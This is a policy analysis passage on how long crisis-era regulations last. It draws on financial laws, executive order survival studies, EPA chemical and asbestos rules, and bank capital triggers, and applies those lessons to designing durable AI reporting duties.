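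McDonnell finds some of the crisis laws more useful than others. He considers the Federal Reserve, which Congress created after the panic of 1907, useful on balance despite its poor performance in the Depression. Federal deposit insurance, introduced in 1933, ended contagious runs on ordinary banks. He finds it hard to justify a 1933 limit on the interest banks could pay depositors, or the separation of commercial from investment banking, though he notes that some very good economists disagree about the separation. The interest limits have largely gone, while deposit insurance remains. McDonnell sees this as some evidence that bad rules tend to disappear and good ones to last, perhaps because bad rules cost more and so provoke more opposition.

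McDonnell uses simple mathematics to show how a country could have the right amount of regulation overall and still get every individual rule badly wrong. Suppose each rule *i* has an actual strictness Aᵢ and an ideal strictness Oᵢ. The overall error is E = Σ(Aᵢ − Oᵢ), and the squared error is S = Σ(Aᵢ − Oᵢ)². If one rule is three units too strict and another is three units too weak, E is zero but S is 18. McDonnell thinks the American record on individual rules is mixed, with some sign that S shrinks over time.

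He concedes that the evidence is too weak to settle the dispute and that scholars tend to find what they expect. He also admits that the 2012 law that loosened securities rules came too soon after a crisis to fit his theory. He judges some rules partly by their popularity, noting, for example, that few people want to abolish deposit insurance. But people can become attached to bad rules too, so a rule's survival is only weak evidence that it is good.

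### When should a rule be hard to undo?

Weakening rules through later exemptions and lax enforcement is a mistake if the rules were mostly sound, but a repair if they were mostly wrong. A legislature that passes a rule during a scare cannot know whether the rule is sound, but it can compare the harm of weakening a sound rule with the harm of keeping a bad one.

Suppose the hypothetical duty to report dangerous test results has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, losing it would raise the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, an expected loss of $100 million. If it is misconceived, keeping it would also cost $100 million, because companies would do pointless paperwork and avoid running useful tests.

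Now suppose the mood turns and a new government reconsiders the duty. If the duty is easy to undo, the government has a 50 per cent chance of removing it if it is sound and an 80 per cent chance if it is mistaken. If it is hard to undo, those chances fall to 10 and 20 per cent. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

- Easy to undo: (0.6 × 0.5 × 100) + (0.4 × 0.2 × 100) = 30 + 8 = 38
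- Hard to undo: (0.6 × 0.1 × 100) + (0.4 × 0.8 × 100) = 6 + 32 = 38

The designs tie, so a small change in the assumptions decides the matter.

| Assumptions | Cost if easy to undo | Cost if hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | $38m | $38m |
| 80% chance the rule is sound | $44m | $24m |
| 40% chance the rule is sound | $32m | $52m |
| 40% chance, but a $50bn accident | $112m | $68m |
| Original case, but if the rule is easy to undo, the government removes a sound one only 10% of the time | $14m | $38m |

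With the original removal rates, making the rule hard to undo is better when 0.4*pL* > 0.6(1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the rule is sound, *L* is the harm from removing a sound rule and *C* is the harm from keeping a mistaken one. If the two harms are equal, the rule needs more than a 60 per cent chance of being sound. If removing a sound rule does five times as much harm as keeping a mistaken one, 24 per cent is enough. So it can make sense to entrench a rule that is probably mistaken, if the accident it might prevent is bad enough.

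The last row of the table matters just as much, because later officials should be free to change the rules if they can tell good ones from bad. Romano and Coffee disagree about how well those officials would choose, as well as about the quality of the original laws. Coffee expects lobbyists to determine which rules are removed, whereas Romano expects a later Congress with better information to choose more wisely than one acting in a panic.

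A legislature can also combine the designs by making the duty hard to abolish and its details easy to correct. If this keeps the chance of losing a sound duty at 10 per cent but raises the chance of fixing a mistaken one to 60 per cent, the expected cost in the original case falls to $22 million. Jordan and Moore found the same combination in Europe's most durable climate policies.

In real life, unlike in the example, a bad rule can itself make a disaster more likely, for instance if companies stop looking for dangerous abilities because they would have to report them. The harm from keeping a mistaken rule then grows with the size of the possible accident, so high stakes no longer automatically favour entrenchment.

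### Applying the argument to AI

The people most worried about locking in errors doubt that anyone can write sound AI rules yet. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends "permissionless innovation", in which governments would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards. This approach would create few new rules to entrench.

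In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts rules on how people use AI, but doubts that governments can restrain the development of more capable systems for long. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, so inspectors would find it harder to identify than a uranium enrichment plant. Countries that obeyed a treaty would hold themselves back while their rivals carried on. Doctors, farmers and teachers would lose from restraint as well as AI companies, so Koonin thinks no administration could sustain it indefinitely. This resembles Coffee's point that nearly everybody likes easy credit.

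Most Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they would accept slower development to keep safety rules, which counts somewhat against Koonin's argument. Koonin replies that domestic opposition is mostly about energy use and applications such as hiring and policing, rather than whether America should lead the field. His argument applies much more to limits on development than to a duty to report test results, since he wants leading developers to be transparent and accountable.

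Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate AI without yet imposing heavy rules. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They also assume that capable institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may have no staff, information or legal powers when it needs them. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, stronger security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the main cost to fall on taxpayers.

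The US AI Safety Institute survived the swing of 2025, which supports them in part. But "negligible" is optimistic for a list that includes mandatory testing, and a hostile administration can reduce the capacity it inherits.

Dodd-Frank's pay provision poses a harder problem for this strategy. Section 956 gave regulators broad powers, which Coffee considers adequate, but they never finished a rule despite having most of a decade to do so. Keeping an option open helps only if officials are willing to use it, and they may be least willing during calm years, when they have time to use it well.

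Others want strict rules now, because a mistake could be impossible to reverse. Bullock (2026) describes this position as restricting frontier models until developers can adequately prove that the models are safe. The worked example shows the appeal, since a large enough accident outweighs almost any amount of wasted compliance. Winter and Bullock object that strict rules could delay benefits and push development into countries with less oversight. They also argue that a principle that starts from uncertainty about the risks gives little guidance on what to regulate.

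That last objection is a stronger argument against particular rules than against acting early. If harm could be irreversible, having no protection when it arrives is dangerous, but the first version of the protection may still be wrong. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a better reason to make oversight hard to abolish altogether than to freeze a particular test or threshold.

### Should one majority bind the next?

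Any attempt to make a rule durable faces a democratic objection. A legislature elected during a scare has no better claim to govern than one elected five years later, and it may know less. If voters come to think a rule does more harm than good, their representatives should be able to remove it.

Romano goes further and argues that regular votes on crisis laws would improve democracy. She would rather leave the future of these laws to elected legislators than to agency officials, whose decisions are often too obscure or technical for the public to follow. This is one reason she wants such laws to expire unless Congress renews them.

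Coffee replies that a crisis is one of the few moments when a majority can overcome an entrenched industry, and that the later weakening reflects the wishes of an organised minority. If so, protecting the law would protect the majority's decision. Romano counters with research by the political scientist Mark Smith, who found that when businesses unite behind a controversial policy and win, they win because the public agrees with them. Both could be right about different cases, since Smith studied open contests over controversial policies, while much of the weakening that worries Coffee happens in agencies, where few voters are watching.

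Coffee's own remedy shows how hard it is to protect a majority's decision without taking power away from later majorities. He proposes a permanent watchdog that would review changes to the rules and whose members would choose their own successors. This would help the watchdog resist political pressure but leave it with a weak democratic mandate. Coffee accepts that Congress could abolish it at any time.

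A more modest protection would require governments to make major changes openly. If exemptions as broad as the Treasury's under the Corporate Transparency Act required an act of Congress, a later majority could still repeal the duty, but it would have to do so in public. This answers most of the democratic objection, and it should appeal to Romano as well as Coffee. It would also slow the removal of bad rules, but much less than requiring a two-thirds vote would.

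Defenders of durable rules can also point out that disasters limit later majorities more than statutes do. A future Congress can repeal an unnecessary reporting duty, but it cannot bring back people who died in an accident the duty would have prevented. This reply is only as strong as the evidence that the rule would prevent such an accident, and there is little such evidence for most proposed AI rules.

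### Where finance is a poor guide

McDonnell's fairly optimistic view of the long run depends on crises recurring. William Jennings Bryan proposed federal deposit insurance after the panic of 1893, a few states tried their own schemes after the panic of 1907, and Congress adopted a national one in 1933. The country went through three major crises before it had a rule that worked, and it survived all of them.

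An AI catastrophe might not allow for that kind of learning. In the worst cases that researchers discuss, no functioning government would be left to improve the rules. Legislators could learn a great deal from a lesser disaster, such as an epidemic caused by an engineered virus, but it would do more harm than anyone would accept from an experiment. If the rules are right on average only after several crises, that does little to help people who might not survive the first.

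The causes of the swings also differ. In Coffee's cycle, rules tighten after a crash that hurts millions of people and weaken as those people lose interest. The AI alarms of 2023 and 2026 followed new products and expert warnings, without a comparable disaster. Public concern did not fade before the rollback of 2025, either. Trump revoked Biden's order after winning an election, without years of quiet lobbying over its details. AI rules may therefore be tightened or loosened much faster than financial ones, because officials can change their minds without waiting for the public to forget.

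Quiet years are also harder to interpret in AI than in finance. If nothing goes wrong for a decade, officials cannot easily tell whether a safety rule worked or was never needed. In finance the next crash usually gives some indication, but with AI the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. Near misses, such as the hacking incidents companies disclosed in 2026, can supply some of this evidence. Governments can learn from such incidents only if they hear about them, so a duty to report them is worth protecting, even for officials who doubt the stricter rules it might lead to.

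## Is a statute safer than an executive order or an agency rule?

A statute is generally safer, but mostly in the narrow sense that it remains law. Whether it still has any effect depends on how much it requires officials to do and how much it merely allows.

An agency rule can outlast the executive order that prompted it. On 20 January 2025, a single order revoked both Biden's AI order and his Order 13990, on climate and the environment. According to the Office of Management and Budget, Order 13990 had led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to tighten its rule on chemical accidents in 2024. The AI order lost its force that day, but the chemical rule was still law in September 2026 because EPA needed a full rulemaking to change it. By then, that rulemaking was well advanced.

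### How long executive orders last

The political scientist Sharece Thrower has done much of the work on this question. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), she studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis to estimate how likely an order was to be revoked at a given time if it had lasted until then. She found that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed features and the changing political climate.

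Her later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, also counts smaller changes. Presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 per cent, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, and some orders fall into more than one group. Presidents were less likely to alter an order when they faced a hostile or cohesive Congress or high public disapproval. Herhalt, interviewing Thrower for the Hoover Institution, cited an average of five years before an order is first amended and up to thirteen before it is revoked, whereas Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months.

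Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in Thrower's data and found that the same political condition could appear to lengthen an order's life, shorten it or make no clear difference, depending on which control variables they included. The most robust result was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with. One Reagan order of 1986 cancelled more than 360 others, about 23 per cent of all the revocations in the original data. The White House called those orders "obsolete or inactive", so a count of revocations includes the removal of outdated orders as well as political reversals.

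Lowande and Poznansky checked whether a president revoked each of some 6,400 executive orders during the next presidential term. Presidents revoked about 11 per cent in that time, and the risk was roughly 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Over the whole period, presidents revoked 30 per cent of ordinary orders but only 21 per cent of those that directly moved, released or committed government property or staff.

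One of their cases explains the gap. In 2015 Obama recalled some military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this changed almost nothing because the government had already scrapped much of the equipment, and in Michigan the National Guard had blown up old vehicles for target practice. The US AI Safety Institute lasted longer than its order for a somewhat similar reason.

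### What a yearly risk adds up to

If a rule has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so small yearly risks add up quickly.

| Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

The 11 per cent risk that Lowande and Poznansky found is just under 3 per cent a year if spread evenly over a four-year term. At that rate, an average order has about a 75 per cent chance of lasting ten years. But the average order is a poor guide to a contested one, because it may concern something few successors care about, such as pay scales or a parcel of public land.

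An executive order's survival also depends far more on how many hostile presidents take office than on how many ordinary years pass. Suppose a contested order has a 1 per cent chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 40 per cent chance in the first year of a hostile president. If one such president takes office within ten years, the order has about a 55 per cent chance of surviving the decade. If two do, the chance is about 33 per cent.

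A statute that depends on an agency rule can fail if the legislature repeals the statute or the agency guts the rule. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 per cent for repeal and 8 per cent for gutting the rule, and the two risks are independent. The statute then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but the chance that both the statute and the rule survive is only 39 per cent. A study that counted only repeals would therefore overstate how long the law is likely to protect people.

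### How often Congress undoes its own laws

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, catalogued every major statutory repeal from 1877 to 2012 and found 89, or about two every three years. This count doesn't give the yearly risk of repeal for any one law, but it is small for a legislature that passed major laws throughout the period. The repeals came in bursts. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), Congress repeals more when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned to power after a long spell in the minority.

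Amendment is a more common threat. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined how long significant federal laws kept their original terms. Laws written by diverse coalitions were amended sooner than those written by strong, unified ones, which could entrench what they wanted. According to a Grantome report on Maltzman and Shipan's later research, laws passed under divided government are also amended sooner.

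This result seems to conflict with the usual advice to seek support from both parties. The reason may be that compromise laws leave more disagreements for later Congresses to settle. However, Maltzman and Shipan count a law as changed whether Congress strengthened or weakened it, so their result does not show that bipartisan safety laws are more likely to be severely weakened. A law that one party passes alone may go longer without amendment and then face a concerted effort to repeal it.

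Scheffler (2024) shows that Congress and the courts repealed or scaled back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Democrats passed in 2010 without Republican votes. Some of these provisions were cut before they took effect, and some with little public notice. Scheffler attributes this partly to trade-offs between getting the law passed and making it hard to undo. Most studies of repeal would still count the law as surviving, because Republicans failed to repeal it as a whole.

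Programmes are more fragile than the laws that authorise them. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every domestic programme the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. Congress regularly restructured, resized and ended them, and a programme was more at risk when the partisan make-up of Congress had shifted since its creation. Federal agencies are also terminated more often than their reputation for permanence suggests.

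None of these studies compares orders, rules and statutes directly. A revocation, a repeal, an amendment and the end of a programme are different events, so their rates cannot be ranked. Presidents also tend to use orders for things Congress will not pass, so some orders end early because their subject is contested, and might have ended early as statutes too. Thrower still judges orders less durable than laws or regulations, and the procedures for undoing each support that judgment. The studies agree most clearly that the danger comes from a new government or majority that dislikes what its predecessors did.

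### The chemical accident rule and its four versions

Chemical safety is a closer comparison, because one rule has been through several such changes of government. In 1990 Congress told EPA to write regulations to prevent accidental releases of dangerous chemicals. EPA responded in 1996 with its Risk Management Program, which requires plants that hold more than a set quantity of a listed chemical to assess their hazards, run a prevention programme and plan for emergencies.

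In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. Obama responded with an executive order on chemical safety, and EPA published a stricter rule on 13 January 2017, a week before he left office. After an accident, a plant would have to hire an independent auditor and look for the root cause. Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills would have to study safer technologies. Plants would also have to coordinate more closely with local emergency services and give the public more information.

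The first Trump administration tried to postpone the rule until February 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the postponement in August 2018, but most of the new prevention duties were not due until 2021. In December 2019, EPA repealed the requirements for independent audits, root-cause investigations and safer-technology studies before any plant had to comply with them. It kept the emergency provisions in modified form.

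Biden's EPA restored and extended them in March 2024. The new version required some plants to adopt safer technology as well as study it, and gave workers more power to stop dangerous operations. Plants also had to prepare for natural hazards and power cuts. Most of these duties were due to begin in May 2027.

The second Trump administration announced on 12 March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, which calls the resulting proposal a near-complete reversal. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, proposed rescinding or changing 14 parts of the rule. EPA argued that the 2024 requirements overlapped with workplace safety rules and that no specific data showed some of them would prevent accidents. By 7 August the comment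 period had closed, and the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year. On 24 September Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the rollback as a proposal.

Formal procedure slowed each reversal but did not prevent it. EPA needed almost three years to undo the 2017 rule and more than four to restore it. Long compliance periods weaken that protection. EPA published the 2024 rule in the last year of a presidential term and gave plants three years to prepare, so a new administration had more than two years to act before most duties began. If EPA had finished in the first year of the term, the same three years would have ended just before the next inauguration.

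Legal Planet's *The Roots of Regulatory Robustness* (2017) argues that some of Obama's climate rules would have been harder to undo if EPA had started earlier and companies had already adapted. But companies that expect a law to change have good reason not to invest in compliance, according to the report on Maltzman's research.

Acting early doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, though. Legal Planet predicted in 2017 that Obama's limits on car exhaust emissions would probably survive because they were already in effect. The Trump administration weakened them in 2020.

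The accident rule may also keep changing because reasonable officials could disagree about whether its stricter version is worth the cost. The Office of Management and Budget lists expected savings for companies of about $235–240 million a year from the 2026 proposal. Earthjustice, which opposes the proposal, counts more than 2,800 incidents at covered plants since 2004, with 113 deaths, over 20,000 people injured or seeking treatment, and $6.74 billion in property damage. That damage averages roughly $300 million a year. The stricter rule would have to prevent most of it to justify its cost on property damage alone, but considerably less if deaths, injuries and evacuations are also counted.

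Over the Memorial Day weekend of 2026, 50,000 residents of greater Los Angeles had to leave their homes because a chemical tank was in danger of exploding, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*. Four months later, EPA still had not withdrawn its proposal on toxic chemical rules.

The basic programme of 1996 survived all this, probably in part because of the wording of the Clean Air Act. Under the Act, EPA "shall" issue reasonable regulations to prevent and respond to accidental releases, so an administrator who abolished the whole programme would be breaking the law. A neighbouring clause only authorises EPA to add particular requirements, such as monitoring or training. The Office of Management and Budget lists no legal deadline for the 2026 revision, because no provision requires or forbids it. The disputes since 2017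 have mostly been about what EPA may add to the minimum that the Act requires.

A statute can also let the president waive its requirements. Congress wrote a provision into the Clean Air Act in 1990 that lets any president exempt a plant from toxic air pollution standards for two years at a time if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security favours an exemption. The Trump administration used exemptions for scores of plants covered by a 2024 air pollution rule while it worked on rewriting that rule, according to SEJ's *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026).

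### The asbestos ban that failed under a surviving law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave EPA power to test and restrict industrial chemicals, and Congress left its core provisions almost untouched for forty years. The Act would look like a success in a study of repeals, even though for most of that time it did very little about the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market.

The asbestos ban shows how a court can undo an agency rule. By the 1970s doctors knew that asbestos fibres caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. EPA began work on a rule in 1979 and in July 1989 banned almost all asbestos products, in stages running to 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

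Section 6 of the Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The judges objected that EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without working out the costs and benefits of milder steps, though they did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous. EPA also had not properly examined whether the substitutes were safe. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits. The court calculated that for pipes, shingles and roof coatings, companies would spend $200–300 million to save about seven lives.

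Some of that criticism was reasonable. But if EPA could not justify restricting asbestos after ten years of work, it had little hope of restricting less notorious substances. The law lost most of its practical effect without any legislator voting to weaken it, and EPA did not use section 6 to ban another existing chemical before Congress rewrote the Act in 2016.

The original Act did end the manufacture of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of toxic industrial fluids, in 1979. Congress wrote the ban and its dates into the Act itself, so EPA did not have to prove that a ban was the least burdensome choice. But legislators can do this only for dangers they already understand, and a frontier AI law written this way would need frequent amendment.

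### What makes a statutory duty bite

The 2016 amendments, meant to repair the Act, passed the House by 403 votes to 12, partly because chemical companies faced a growing number of state laws and wanted a more uniform national system. Congress deleted the "least burdensome" test. EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and considers it only when choosing how to restrict the chemical.

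Congress also replaced much of EPA's discretion with duties. An official must act when a statute says "shall" but can choose whether to act when it says "may". Under the amended Act, EPA had to start evaluating ten chemicals within six months and be evaluating at least twenty high-priority chemicals within three and a half years. It has three years to finish each evaluation, with a possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must issue a final rule within two years, though it can extend that deadline too.

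Asbestos was among the first ten. EPA finished evaluating chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported, at the end of 2020. It issued a ban in March 2024, more than a year after the basic two-year deadline. The rule stopped imports of raw chrysotile at once but gave chlorine manufacturers that relied on it five to twelve years to convert their plants.

Opponents, some of whom thought the ban too strict and others too weak, challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down an earlier ban. In June 2025 EPA told the court it would reconsider the rule, which it expected to take about 30 months. After public criticism, it dropped that plan in July and said it would defend the ban.

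The asbestos ban withstood that first attack better than the 2017 accident rule had, probably in part because of the amended Act. Once EPA finds that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, it must regulate the chemical until the risk is gone. To repeal the ban, EPA would need another way to remove the risk or a new finding that contradicted its own evidence. Asbestos's terrible reputation must have helped too. Less famous chemicals get less attention, and *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reports that in July 2026 EPA gave companies more time to install air monitors and safety equipment for workers handling two of them.

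Deadlines matter little if nobody can enforce them. Both the Clean Air Act and the Toxic Substances Control Act let citizens sue EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. A campaign group can therefore ask a judge to set a date by which EPA must act. The judge can order EPA to issue a rule but normally cannot tell it what the rule should contain, so a reluctant agency can comply by issuing a weak one. Deadline lawsuits can also pull staff away from more urgent problems.

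A firm instruction in a statute is not enough to make regulators act. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress said that regulators "shall" issue rules on bankers' pay within nine months, but missing the deadline had no automatic consequence, and the banks were content to wait. Regulators had still not put that section into effect when Coffee wrote.

A default rule attaches a consequence to an agency's inaction. Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA and wait 90 days, and it could start production if EPA did not act. Since 2016, the company has had to wait until EPA decides. Inaction now blocks production, which gives manufacturers a reason to want the office that reviews new chemicals well staffed.

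Congress used a stronger default for hazardous waste in 1984. It banned the burial of various kinds of untreated waste after set dates unless EPA had issued treatment standards. Companies that depended on landfill preferred almost any workable standard to a total ban, so they had a strong reason to press EPA to finish. EPA had missed many ordinary deadlines, but it largely met these.

For the hypothetical AI reporting duty, the statute could by default apply the 10^26 threshold and a named set of biological tests until the safety office replaced them. If a hostile administration froze the office's work, the original duty would remain. The administration could still leave the duty unenforced, unless the law let someone else sue to enforce it.

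Defaults have a drawback after a panic. If legislators in a hurry name a useless test, it stays compulsory until the office replaces it, which an office with no staff will never do. A strict default could also let a backlog block every new model, even safe ones. These problems are tolerable for a reporting duty, where the default means some paperwork for companies, but much more serious for a licence. Drafters could let a company propose an equivalent test and use it if the office does not object within, say, 60 days, though that would bring back some of the weakness of the 1976 law.

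### The executive orders that presidents keep

White House review of regulations shows that a policy can last for decades without much statutory protection. In 1981 Reagan ordered executive agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of their major rules and submit their drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Congress had created that office in 1980 to control government paperwork, but its power to review regulations came largely from the President.

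Many Democrats saw the system as a way to block regulation and expected the next Democratic president to abolish it. Clinton did formally repeal Reagan's order in 1993, as Stuart Shapiro recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Which of Trump's Regulatory Reforms Are Likely to Last?*. But Clinton's replacement order, Executive Order 12866, kept cost-benefit analysis and central review. Later presidents of both parties kept that framework, and EPA still cited it in its 2026 proposal on chemical accidents.

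Shapiro argues that presidents get blamed for what agencies do, so they want to see rules before they come out. Cost-benefit analysis can also justify either a strict rule or a lax one. *The Durability of Regulatory Oversight* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion after examining six changes of president. Whatever their philosophy, presidents struggle to control many scattered agencies, and the office's permanent staff offer expertise that political appointees lack.

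Shapiro also made predictions from his theory, and they were partly right. He expected a later president to discard Trump's requirement that agencies remove two rules for each new one, because it served only deregulation, and Biden revoked it on his first day. Shapiro also expected presidents of any party to keep White House review of tax regulations, which Trump's officials had introduced in 2018, but the Biden administration ended it in 2023. Being useful to a successor evidently helps a policy survive, but a president may still give up a useful power.

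An order can also last by changing who has influence. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, which uses a mathematical model, argues that groups too weak to win in Congress can use a sympathetic president's order to gain strength and soften the opposition. By the time a less friendly president takes office, reversing the order may no longer be worthwhile. An order that paid independent laboratories to test AI models might work this way if the laboratories and their clients then lobbied to keep the funding.

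Presidents tend to keep policies that are useful to them. Even an administration that distrusts regulation can use a confidential report about a model that could help build a weapon, because the report concerns national security and does not oblige the government to act. Such an administration has less use for publishing the report, fining a developer or delaying a launch. An executive order may therefore be a reasonable way to set up government testing and information-gathering, but duties that a hostile president would want to drop need a statute with a deadline, a default rule and someone able to sue.

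## Do obligations triggered by a measured threshold hold up?

A trigger ties a duty to a measurement, so the duty begins without a new vote when, for example, a bank's capital falls below 8 per cent of its assets or a model's training uses more than 10^26 operations.

In theory, obligations triggered by a measured threshold suit a subject on which opinion keeps swinging. Legislators can agree on a trigger before they know which companies it will affect, and it places little burden on those companies until one of them meets the condition. When that happens, perhaps in the middle of a boom, officials don't have to find the courage to act. McDonnell prefers automatic triggers to discretion for this last reason, in the context of rules that make banks build up extra capital in good times, when regulators tend to relax too. The Federal Reserve adopted a discretionary version of such a rule in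 2016, and by early 2023 had never used it to require extra capital.

Some of these advantages are weaker for AI. Only a handful of companies train the largest models, so each can guess which companies a threshold will affect. A duty that doesn't yet cost companies anything also has few defenders. The Commerce Department, for example, easily cancelled its 2025 export rule before anyone had to comply. A trigger needs a measure that tracks the danger and that companies can't easily manipulate, and McDonnell himself isn't sure that finance has one.

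### How prompt corrective action works

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed American regulators for acting too slowly against failing banks. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which bases what regulators must do on how much capital a bank has. Capital is roughly what the owners would keep if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million of loans and $92 million of deposits has $8 million of capital, so it can lose that much before depositors, or the government fund that insures them, lose anything.

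The law sorts banks into five categories. The ratios below were in force in 2011 and come from *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. "Tier 1" is higher-quality capital, and the first two ratios give riskier assets more weight.

| Tier | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Tier 1, unweighted assets | Main consequence |
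|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Regulators must take a stronger step, such as forcing a share sale or replacing managers |
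| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank's worst capital ratio determines its tier. In GAO's example, a fast-growing bank with ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 per cent counts as undercapitalised, although it passes the first two tests. Regulators can also move a bank down a tier for unsafe practices. A critically undercapitalised bank can stay open beyond 90 days only if its main regulator and the deposit insurer agree, and record why another course would work better than closing it.

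### What happened after 2008

The system had an easy start, with no bank failures between June 2004 and January 2007. Then the financial crisis came, and 157 banks failed in 2010 alone.

From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three tiers. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. The median loss on those 270 failed banks was 27.7 per cent of their assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without first entering the bottom tiers. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action may have cut losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

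The main problem was that a bank's capital drops when it records its losses, which may be long after borrowers stop paying. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. GAO found that unpaid loans, a shortage of easily sold assets, and heavy concentration in one kind of lending gave warning a year or two ahead.

But an earlier trigger would cause more false alarms. In GAO's model, an average bank had a 2.8 per cent chance of failing within a year. A large rise in unpaid loans (one standard deviation) increased that to 7.8 per cent. If regulators had intervened in every bank with that level of risk, about 92 in 100 would have survived the year without intervention. Those banks would have complained loudly, many of them with good reason.

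Regulators also hesitated. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. Regulators often took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before a bank failed or entered the bottom tiers. The 1991 law also let them act on weak management or poor lending, but GAO had already found in 2007 that they rarely used that power.

Regulators told GAO that the mandatory steps were still useful. The 90-day rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to give them more time, and advance notice of a closure brought higher bids from buyers. Many banks also held extra capital to stay out of the bottom tiers. GAO's comparison of losses can't measure that last benefit because it leaves out banks that avoided trouble this way.

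The law requiring prompt corrective action survived the financial crisis, and regulators raised some of its ratios in 2015. But it protected the insurance fund much less than Congress intended.

### The $50 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act used a simpler measure, a bank's size. It required the Fed to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, liquid assets, stress tests (which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis) and plans for an orderly closure. Congress wrote the number into the Act and didn't index it to inflation, so ordinary growth pushed more mid-sized banks over the threshold. Even Barney Frank, one of the Act's namesakes, came to think the threshold was too low.

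In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the stricter standards to $250 billion in assets. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion would now face lighter rules unless the Fed acted. The Fed could still apply most of the stricter standards to them, but only to promote financial stability or a bank's own soundness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. In 2019 the Fed chose to apply a reduced set of standards to banks with $100 billion or more and gave growing banks long periods to adjust.

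Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

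The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review names four causes:

- SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not fully see how vulnerable the bank had become.
- When supervisors did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.
- The Fed's response to the 2018 law, and a change in its attitude to supervision, lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

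The Fed had also raised the asset threshold for supervision by its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. The team that took over in 2021 had about 20 people instead of eight, but SVB's first official stress test was not due until 2024. Under the old rules, SVB would have taken one in 2020.

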